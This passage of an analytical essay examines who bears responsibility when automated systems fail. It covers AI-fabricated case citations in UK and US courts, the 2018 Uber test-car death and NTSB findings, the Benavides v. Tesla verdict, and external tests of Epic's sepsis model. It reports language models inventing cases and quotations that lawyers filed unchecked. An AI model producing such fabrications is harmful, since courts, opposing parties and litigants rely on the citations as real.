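The council's solicitor couldn't find the cases and wrote to Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had hired the barrister. Its staff asked the barrister for copies and received none. They then sent the council a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI for legal research, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in her search results without realising what they were. The High Court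 said that either she had cited fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue.

The court heard a second case alongside this one, in which a solicitor filed authorities that his client had found with public AI tools. Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error* reports that the solicitor admitted he had not verified them and that the court referred him to his regulator. The law centre had also relied on someone else's research, that of its barrister. It had never routinely checked barristers' citations, and its staff had not imagined that a barrister would cite cases that didn't exist.

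The High Court said that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on somebody else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments. The judges compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. They found plenty of published guidance but concluded that guidance "on its own is insufficient", as quoted in Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025). They therefore told heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators to take practical measures.

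American courts also put the duty on the lawyer. In 2024 Elrod's court, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals, considered requiring anyone who filed a document to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Many commenters replied that existing rules already required accuracy, and the court dropped the idea. In February 2026 it fined a lawyer $2,500 over a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, and Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse".

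Law firms are supposed to make checking citations routine. Vaquill quotes the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, under which managing lawyers "must establish clear policies" on generative AI. Under the opinion, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. Haringey Law Centre adopted a stricter rule after its case, requiring staff to check every citation from any barrister. Even wealthy firms can fail to check. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* describes how Sullivan & Cromwell, an elite New York firm, apologised in April 2026 for a court filing full of AI errors, including invented citations.

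### What vendors and developers take on

AI companies give users much the same instruction as the courts do. In terms of use published in December 2024, OpenAI told users not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information" and to evaluate its accuracy before using it. The advice is sensible, and lawyers are better able to follow it than most people. But the terms bind the customer, while much of the harm falls on others. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a New York judge's complaint that filings with invented citations waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court.

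People who don't know they are using AI are unlikely to remember a warning about it. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post from November 2026, quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) finds that the tools in Charlotin's database include Grammarly, which is best known as a proofreading program. These cases might fall outside a law firm's policy on "AI research", but a duty to check every citation, whatever its source, would cover them.

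Developers have concentrated on making models wrong less often. Elrod cites OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) in support of her view that the problem has "no end in sight", but OpenAI's researchers were more hopeful than that. They argued that models guess partly because the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong or blank answer earns none, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which is never worse than leaving a blank. Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the test sets in advance. Then

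expected score of a guess = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model does best by admitting ignorance unless it is at least 90% sure.

Error rates have come down, though they depend heavily on the task. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that rate for a Google model on Artificial Analysis's test of factual questions, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Legal research products retrieve real documents before the model writes, to reduce errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that put these products' hallucination rates at 17% to 33%. That article tested products that are now old, and it counted misdescriptions of real sources as well as inventions. In April 2026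 a federal appeals court ruled in a case involving a lawyer who had used one of these products, Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court wrote, as quoted by Vaquill, that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

### Why rarer errors can leave the hazard in place

The risk of at least one false citation grows with the number of citations in a filing, just as the risk of a successful injection grows with repeated attempts. If each of 20 citations has an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that chance. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes one appeal with 23 fake citations.

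Now suppose a better model reduces the 2% to 0.5%. The share of filings with a false citation falls to 9.5%. A lawyer who files one such brief a month and checks all of it would find something wrong about once in ten months. After half a year of finding nothing, she may well decide that the checks are a waste of time. What reaches the court depends on both the model and the lawyer:

P(false filing) = P(at least one false citation) × P(lawyer doesn't check)

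If lawyers using the older model check 90% of their filings, 3.3% of all filings go to court with a false citation. If lawyers using the better model check only 60%, the figure is 3.8%. The better model's advantage disappears once checking falls below about 65%. These checking rates are hypothetical, and the real ones are unknown. Charlotin's falling totals suggest that checking has not declined enough to cancel the gains, at least for mistakes that courts notice.

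Growing use of AI, like declining checks, makes invented citations in filings more likely. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

### Experiments on following wrong advice

Laboratory studies support the worry that people will accept a confident falsehood. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and some could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Compared with working without the assistant, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and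 telling them how they had done did not eliminate the pattern. This is relevant to court sanctions, which also penalise errors, though a few cents on a puzzle are a much weaker incentive than a threat to someone's career.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two main kinds of remedy that researchers have tried. Some encourage people to look at the evidence themselves, while others help people understand how reliable the system is, often by having it explain its answers.

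Explanations can make people more likely to accept a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025), which the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) singles out, found this effect among 308 people who answered questions with a model's help. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the response came with sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) describes the same weakness: people notice when a model is inconsistent more readily than when it is incorrect.

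Sources help readers who open them, but that benefit doesn't carry over easily to court filings that cite invented cases, because the source itself doesn't exist. A case name, a volume number and a panel of judges all make it look as if somebody has done the research. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they give a claim little support.

Warnings have a weaker record. In *To rely or not to rely?* (2025), 400 people worked on logic questions from the US law school admission test or estimated quantities from pictures. They answered each question alone, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. The advice came with a permanent disclaimer for some people, had the model's least certain words highlighted for others, and for a third group implied the answer without stating it. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally did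 not make people better at telling good advice from bad. The review cites this as the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. A clause in the terms of use would probably be less effective than a disclaimer beside every answer, because few people read the terms and nobody sees them while working.

The distinction between relying less and relying better can be written as

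discrimination = P(accept | advice is right) − P(accept | advice is wrong)

If a warning lowers acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 50%, and of right advice from 90% to 80%, the gap stays at 30 percentage points, so people are warier but no better at telling right advice from wrong. This is little help to someone who must decide from the advice alone, because they also reject more right advice. A lawyer who distrusts a genuine citation can look it up in a few minutes and confirm that it is real. General suspicion is therefore more useful in legal research than it was in these experiments, provided it leads the lawyer to check the database.

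Having the model state its uncertainty has worked somewhat better. In *"I'm not sure, but ..."* (2024), 404 people, most of them helped by an AI search engine, answered medical questions. When the system hedged in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more answers right, mostly because they followed fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The method depends on the model hedging where it is likely to be wrong, because a model that hedged about real cases but not invented ones would mislead its users further.

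Forced reflection makes people think before they can accept an answer. In the classic study, which predates chatbots, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These steps reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people rated the most effective designs worst. A vendor competing for customers has little reason to add such a step, but a law firm could impose one, for example by refusing to file a brief until someone has attached a copy of each cited case. *Is That Clear?* (2026) points to evidence that people also rely less on bad advice when checking it becomes more worthwhile.

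Most of these participants were ordinary volunteers who had nothing to look up and no professional licence at risk, so the results can't show how often a lawyer would miss an invented case. Lawyers also work under pressures that a short online study leaves out. Haringey Law Centre, for example, had few staff and a very large number of cases. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites older research in aviation, medicine and the military, where people were especially likely to skip independent checks under cognitive load. Anyone who has to supervise a mostly reliable machine faces the same difficulty.

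### Whether a clear duty is enough

Many lawyers see no responsibility gap here. Above the Law, a legal news site, has published an article arguing that although AI makes mistakes, "the fault lies with legal practitioners" when fake cases end up in court. Clio likewise suggests that lawyers need to follow the existing rules more than they need new ones. For lawyers, this seems right by definition, because a responsibility gap exists only where no party has both the duty and the means to address the hazard. Lawyers have known about this hazard since 2023, have an undisputed duty to verify citations, and can do so cheaply. The Free Law Project, a non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers a free tool that checks whether a case exists, and its service for developers compares every citation in a brief with a collection of more than 18 million.

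Having such a party has not been enough to stop the errors. In the New York appeal with 23 fake citations, the lawyer's opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. After the other side pointed this out, the reply brief acknowledged "a serious error" and then cited more nonexistent cases. In June 2026, Masnick, who runs the site Techdirt, described another such case, in which lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation filed a corrected brief with further inventions. The barrister in *Ayinde* also put nonexistent cases before a second court. The second hearing came a week after the first judge criticised her, but she may have written the documents before then, so this isn't clear evidence that she ignored a warning.

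These lawyers knew the rule and that someone was watching. Perhaps they were short of time and used the same tool again to repair the damage. Nobody has published a rate of reoffending, and journalists are more likely to write about a lawyer who does it twice than about one who learns from a fine.

Weak penalties are a possible explanation. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers in October 2026, Vaquill found that 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Suppose that checking 20 citations takes three hours and that the lawyer values her time at $300 an hour. If a third of her briefs contain a false citation and courts catch half of those, the expected fine is

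0.33 × 0.5 × $3,000 ≈ $495

against $900 for the checking. A lawyer who cared only about fines would take the chance. Most care far more about their reputation, and some penalties are much heavier. Vaquill reports one of more than $110,000 and another case in which two lawyers were suspended for six months. But judges don't agree on how severe to be. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority settled for a reminder to "exercise care and diligence" and a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

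The trend also suggests that the duty to file accurate papers doesn't alone determine how many false citations reach the courts. That duty was in force throughout, while cases multiplied in 2025 and then seemed to decline during 2026. Wider use of chatbots can explain the rise, and better models can explain the decline, as Charlotin believes. Courts also became stricter over the same period, so sanctions may have contributed to the decline. Nobody knows how many invented cases lawyers catch before filing, which is where a duty to check would help most.

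Scientists are as responsible for their references as lawyers are, and they have a similar problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations were hallucinated in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction. A scientific paper has no opponent who, like Haringey's solicitor, has a reason to look up every source.

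The view that there is no gap is harder to defend for people who represent themselves. They account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's count. In the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64 of its 100 entries to them, though some of the 100 are only suspected AI errors. They can face court penalties too, but they have no training in legal research, no firm with a policy and often no money for a lawyer. They could find out that a case doesn't exist with a free lookup tool if they knew to use one.

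The companies that supply the tools could do part of this checking for everyone. An ordinary program can search a database to see whether a case exists, without relying on the model. The Free Law Project already lets several AI assistants look up real cases in its records. Vendors could run such a search by default and flag every citation it doesn't find, which would help the prosecutor using a search engine as well as the litigant using a chatbot. The professional rules that bind lawyers don't require vendors to do this.

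Such a search would miss the errors that are harder to see. Most of the fabricated quotations in *Fletcher* were attributed to real cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but kept the false legal propositions. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case cited for something it doesn't support will pass a citation check and may survive a quick skim. Hicks adds that even the strongest models sometimes concede points the client didn't need to give up. Finding such an error takes a lawyer who knows both the client and the case and who reads the brief closely, even when the last 20 were fine.

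## A test car, its operator and the official investigation

Unlike a lawyer, who can check a citation at any time before filing, the operator of a self-driving test car has to watch the road continuously and may have two seconds to act on what she sees. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat, was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

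### The last six seconds

The car used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software detected objects, classified each as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and predicted its path. It based each prediction on the object's past positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle.

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the past positions. Velocity can't be calculated from a single position, because

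velocity ≈ (new position − old position) / (time between them)

so after most changes of label the software treated a walking woman as stationary. It also had no built-in goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still have inferred that Herzberg was crossing from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never did so even once.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
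|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
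| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software suppressed braking for one second so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision when the second ended, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake as hard as it could just to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

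Uber told the NTSB it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable because a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, although the NTSB doesn't attribute those collisions to false alarms.

The one-second delay probably mattered less than the late prediction. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds and stayed within Uber's limits, it would have lost roughly

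½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph

and hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. After the crash Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have brought the speed down to roughly 25 mph. To stop the car within its limits, the software had to recognise where she was going earlier. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's past positions when its class changed. In the simulation it identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

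### The factory brakes and the second operator

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested a standard XC90 with a moving dummy on a closed course, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber and Volvo resolved the incompatibility within nine months of the crash, partly by changing the frequency of Uber's radars.

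Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two employees to one in autumn 2017. Previously, one had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made recording easier, so Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Other developers, such as GM's Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Watching for pedestrians wasn't the second employee's main job, but they might have noticed one, and Vasquez would have found it harder to watch television beside a colleague.

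A crash of this kind happens only if every safeguard fails:

P(crash) = P(software fails) × P(factory brakes fail, given that) × P(operator fails, given both)

Switching off the factory brakes sets the second term to 1, so the product then depends on the software and the operator. The operator becomes less dependable as the software improves.

### Why people monitor reliable automation poorly

The NTSB analysed video from a camera facing Vasquez. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. Records from a streaming service showed that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two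 to four seconds to start responding and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

The investigators called the operator's inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. Complacency differs from the over-reliance on advice studied in the puzzle experiments because the machine recommends nothing, and the person has to notice when it has gone wrong.

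The research the NTSB cites includes a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Volunteers carried out several simulated flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They did much better when monitoring the engines was their only task. Earlier research on vigilance also found that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

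Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, draws on aviation research with similar findings. Pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and people do badly when they have to take over in an emergency at the last moment. Google's self-driving car designers had decided that they couldn't reasonably solve this "handoff problem" and stopped planning for a car that would hand difficult situations to a human.

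About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the software alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She might have reacted faster in an obvious emergency, but if three seconds was close to her normal response time, a warning at the start of the one-second delay would have come too late.

"Complacency" can also be an unfair label. Moray and Inagaki, whom the NTSB cites, argued in 2000 that it makes sense to check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one. Before calling someone complacent, researchers should work out how often a good monitor would look. In a car at 45 mph, a good monitor must watch the road nearly all the time. On her first loop, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds on the road where she later hit Herzberg, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. The research explains why her attention might have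 wandered, but it is less good at explaining why she had a programme playing before she left the depot, although dozens of uneventful trips may have made this feel safe.

### What Uber and Arizona left undone

Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, although he had no experience in safety management. The company prohibited phone use and had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. These cases show that Uber knew about phone use but not how common it was, because supervisors usually checked only after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the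 crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks are the clearest example of one part of Uber leaving a hazard to another. The company's instructors trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated such pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing this way. Yet the software had no goal for a person crossing away from a crosswalk. In practice, this choice left the hazard to the operator, though the NTSB doesn't record who made it or whether the programmers were counting on the training.

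Uber could have reduced all these risks but had few specific legal duties to do so. Arizona let companies test without an application or safety plan as long as someone was in the car. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states regulate drivers. A test car that relies on both software and a person doesn't fit this division well. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. When the NTSB finished its report, 16 companies had submitted a self-assessment, whereas 62 developers held permits to test in California. Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking broke no federal standard, because none required a car to have it.

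### The criminal case

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes. Two further factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, said in a separate statement that Uber itself had been complacent because it stopped using a second employee when everything was going well.

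Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the car's operator. In March 2019 they announced that they had found no basis for charging Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020 Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud and Snow, 2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Completing probation could reduce her felony to a misdemeanour, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal.

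Because of the plea, no jury decided what Vasquez had been looking at. She told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's logs showed no interaction at the time. Fox News reported that her lawyers later claimed she was reading Uber's staff messaging app while the programme played. The camera couldn't see her phone, so the NTSB used the direction of her gaze and the streaming records to infer that she was watching it. That inference is plausible, but if the lawyers were right, she was distracted by a tool her employer had given her, and Uber would deserve more of the blame.

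### Elish's moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, whereas blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who were used to monitoring it, failed to recover from a stall. News coverage focused more on their mistakes than on the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up.

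She doesn't claim that this always happens. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to its software. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and months of inquiry had identified the manufacturer's fault before the public heard about it.

Elish discussed the Tempe crash before the NTSB finished its investigation, and some of what followed supports her argument. Within days of the crash, the city's police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that charges against the operator were possible. Five years later Vasquez, the operator, was the only person convicted, though she hadn't designed the braking delay, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking or chosen to work alone.

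Other facts fit Elish's idea less well. Vasquez had little control over the system, but the NTSB estimated that she had enough to prevent this crash, and she knew about the ban on phones. Blaming her also did little to protect the technology. Uber suspended all its road tests the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation that May, and the NTSB criticised the company's safety culture at length. Elish's idea describes the criminal case well but explains less about the official investigation.

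The investigators still ranked the operator first among the causes, and this kind of ranking has long had critics. Jerome Lederer, a leading aviation accident investigator, argued in 1974 that "pilot error" doesn't explain why an accident happened, and wanted categories such as error induced by an aircraft's design. In Tempe, any one of several safeguards could have prevented the death, so Vasquez's ability to prevent it doesn't distinguish her from Uber. Her distraction was the last failure and the easiest to see on video, but neither is a good reason to treat it as the main cause. Her conscious breach of a safety rule is, however, a reason to hold her partly responsible.

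### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer, which a prosecution of the driver alone can't do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. As he bent down to pick up his phone, the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

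In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the car news site Electrek. The jurors evidently didn't think that a driver's obvious mistake excused the manufacturer. Their verdict is evidence against a general rule that the nearest human takes all the blame, though McGee still took most of it.

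McGee was a customer, and his idea of what the car could do depended partly on what Tesla told the public. Vasquez had three weeks of training, which covered the software's limitations, so she had less excuse for trusting it. But Uber set her hours, her route and her tasks, and could have watched her through its camera. An employer with that much control arguably bears more of the responsibility for an operator's inattention than a manufacturer does for a customer's.

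Tesla asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside, and she refused in February 2026. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia urged the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that Florida law sets this limit and that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. Based on the $43 million figure for compensation, the limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million. The appeal was still pending in July. A Florida senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems stalled in March.

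Few other juries have had the chance to divide fault in this way. Tesla has tended to settle similar cases shortly before trial, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). It recently settled a case about a driver who died when his Model S hit a fire engine in California in 2023. The judge had allowed the claim that Tesla misled buyers about Autopilot to go ahead, but the confidential settlement leaves that claim undecided.

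### What the investigators could examine together

The NTSB sent specialists in roads, vehicles, company operations, human performance and recorded data. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were formal parties to the investigation. Federal law lets the agency subpoena evidence, though according to its report, Uber supplied the driving data and a playback of the sensor recordings. The police obtained the streaming records.

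Several findings depended on combining evidence that usually belongs to different fields. The investigators matched the video of Vasquez's eyes to the software's log, which let them tell what she and the software had each detected at a given moment. Volvo's engineers used footage of Herzberg to test a system that Uber had switched off. Vasquez told the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". The dashboard video, which television channels played repeatedly, made the road look very dark. Four days after the crash, the police drove the same car slowly along the road at night while NTSB investigators watched. The officer driving could see a colleague dressed like Herzberg from 637 feet away.

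An investigation of this kind can also produce findings against a driver. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. In the email case, no outside investigator examined the summary that Yue's agent used, and her explanation remains unconfirmed.

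The NTSB can't order anyone to act on its findings. It recommended that NHTSA make the safety self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them, and in its covering letter (NTSB, 2019) it asked for a response within 90 days. It also recommended that Arizona require a safety plan before allowing tests. At the time of the report, 20 months after Herzberg's death, other companies could still test there just as Uber had. In July 2018, Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, issued guidance asking developers testing above 25 mph to put a second person in the car or give a lone operator enhanced training. State officials told the investigators that the crash had significantly influenced this guidance.

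## A hospital warning model that met different patients

Many hospitals use software that monitors patients and alerts staff when one of them seems to be getting worse. It is often used to detect sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but in the first hours doctors often can't tell whether a patient has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from the data in their record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

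### The test at Michigan Medicine

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test of the model in 2021. They used 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes during each hospitalisation. Their definition of sepsis combined the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with diagnosis codes accompanied by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours. By that definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or about 7%.

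The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC). If one patient with sepsis and one without it are picked at random, then

AUC = P(the patient with sepsis has the higher score)

so a coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team measured 0.63.

Singh explained the difference in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis patients by billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise, and when. Singh's team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, when a warning is of little use. He added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that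 matters to hospitals or patients.

The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its warnings could reflect that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a later test in which the model did no better than chance when given only data from before patients received any treatment or medical tests for sepsis.

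Michigan's result was fairly typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of the model, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65. But individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Differences between patients seem to explain part of this variation. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals in one network, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

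### What an alert was worth

At the threshold the Michigan team chose, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). It therefore caught 843, which is a sensitivity of 33%. The other 6,128 alerts were false. They make up 17% of the 35,903 hospitalisations without sepsis, so the specificity was 83%. For 1,000 patients, with the share who have sepsis rounded to 7%, these rates give:

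| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

An alert raises the probability of sepsis from 7% to about 13%, so about one alert in eight is correct. Without an alert, the probability falls only to 6% (47/819), which gives a nurse almost no reason to feel reassured.

Doctors had also spotted many of the 843 cases themselves. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in good time. The model flagged 6,971 patients, so staff would have had to check about 38 for each one it might have helped.

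### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses. It said that "each health system needs to set thresholds" for each type of user, and that in live use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

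The argument about thresholds is weak. The Michigan team chose a threshold within the range that Epic recommended. A higher one would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of cases that the model already missed. A hospital can adjust the threshold to suit its staff, but this doesn't improve the model's poor ranking of patients or change the AUC, which depends only on that ranking.

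Epic's point about the 183 patients is better. Sepsis kills many people, and 38 quick checks may be worth doing to treat one of them sooner, provided staff keep responding to the alerts. At one hospital that began screening patients with the score, mortality among high-scoring patients who had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. After adjustment, the odds of a sepsis-related death were 44% lower. A before-and-after comparison at a single hospital can't rule out the effect of other improvements over the same period, but it suggests that a model with a poor AUC can still prompt useful work.

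### The second version

Epic also released version 2 of the model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The new version combines many small decision trees, trains on the hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. These changes address much of Singh's criticism.

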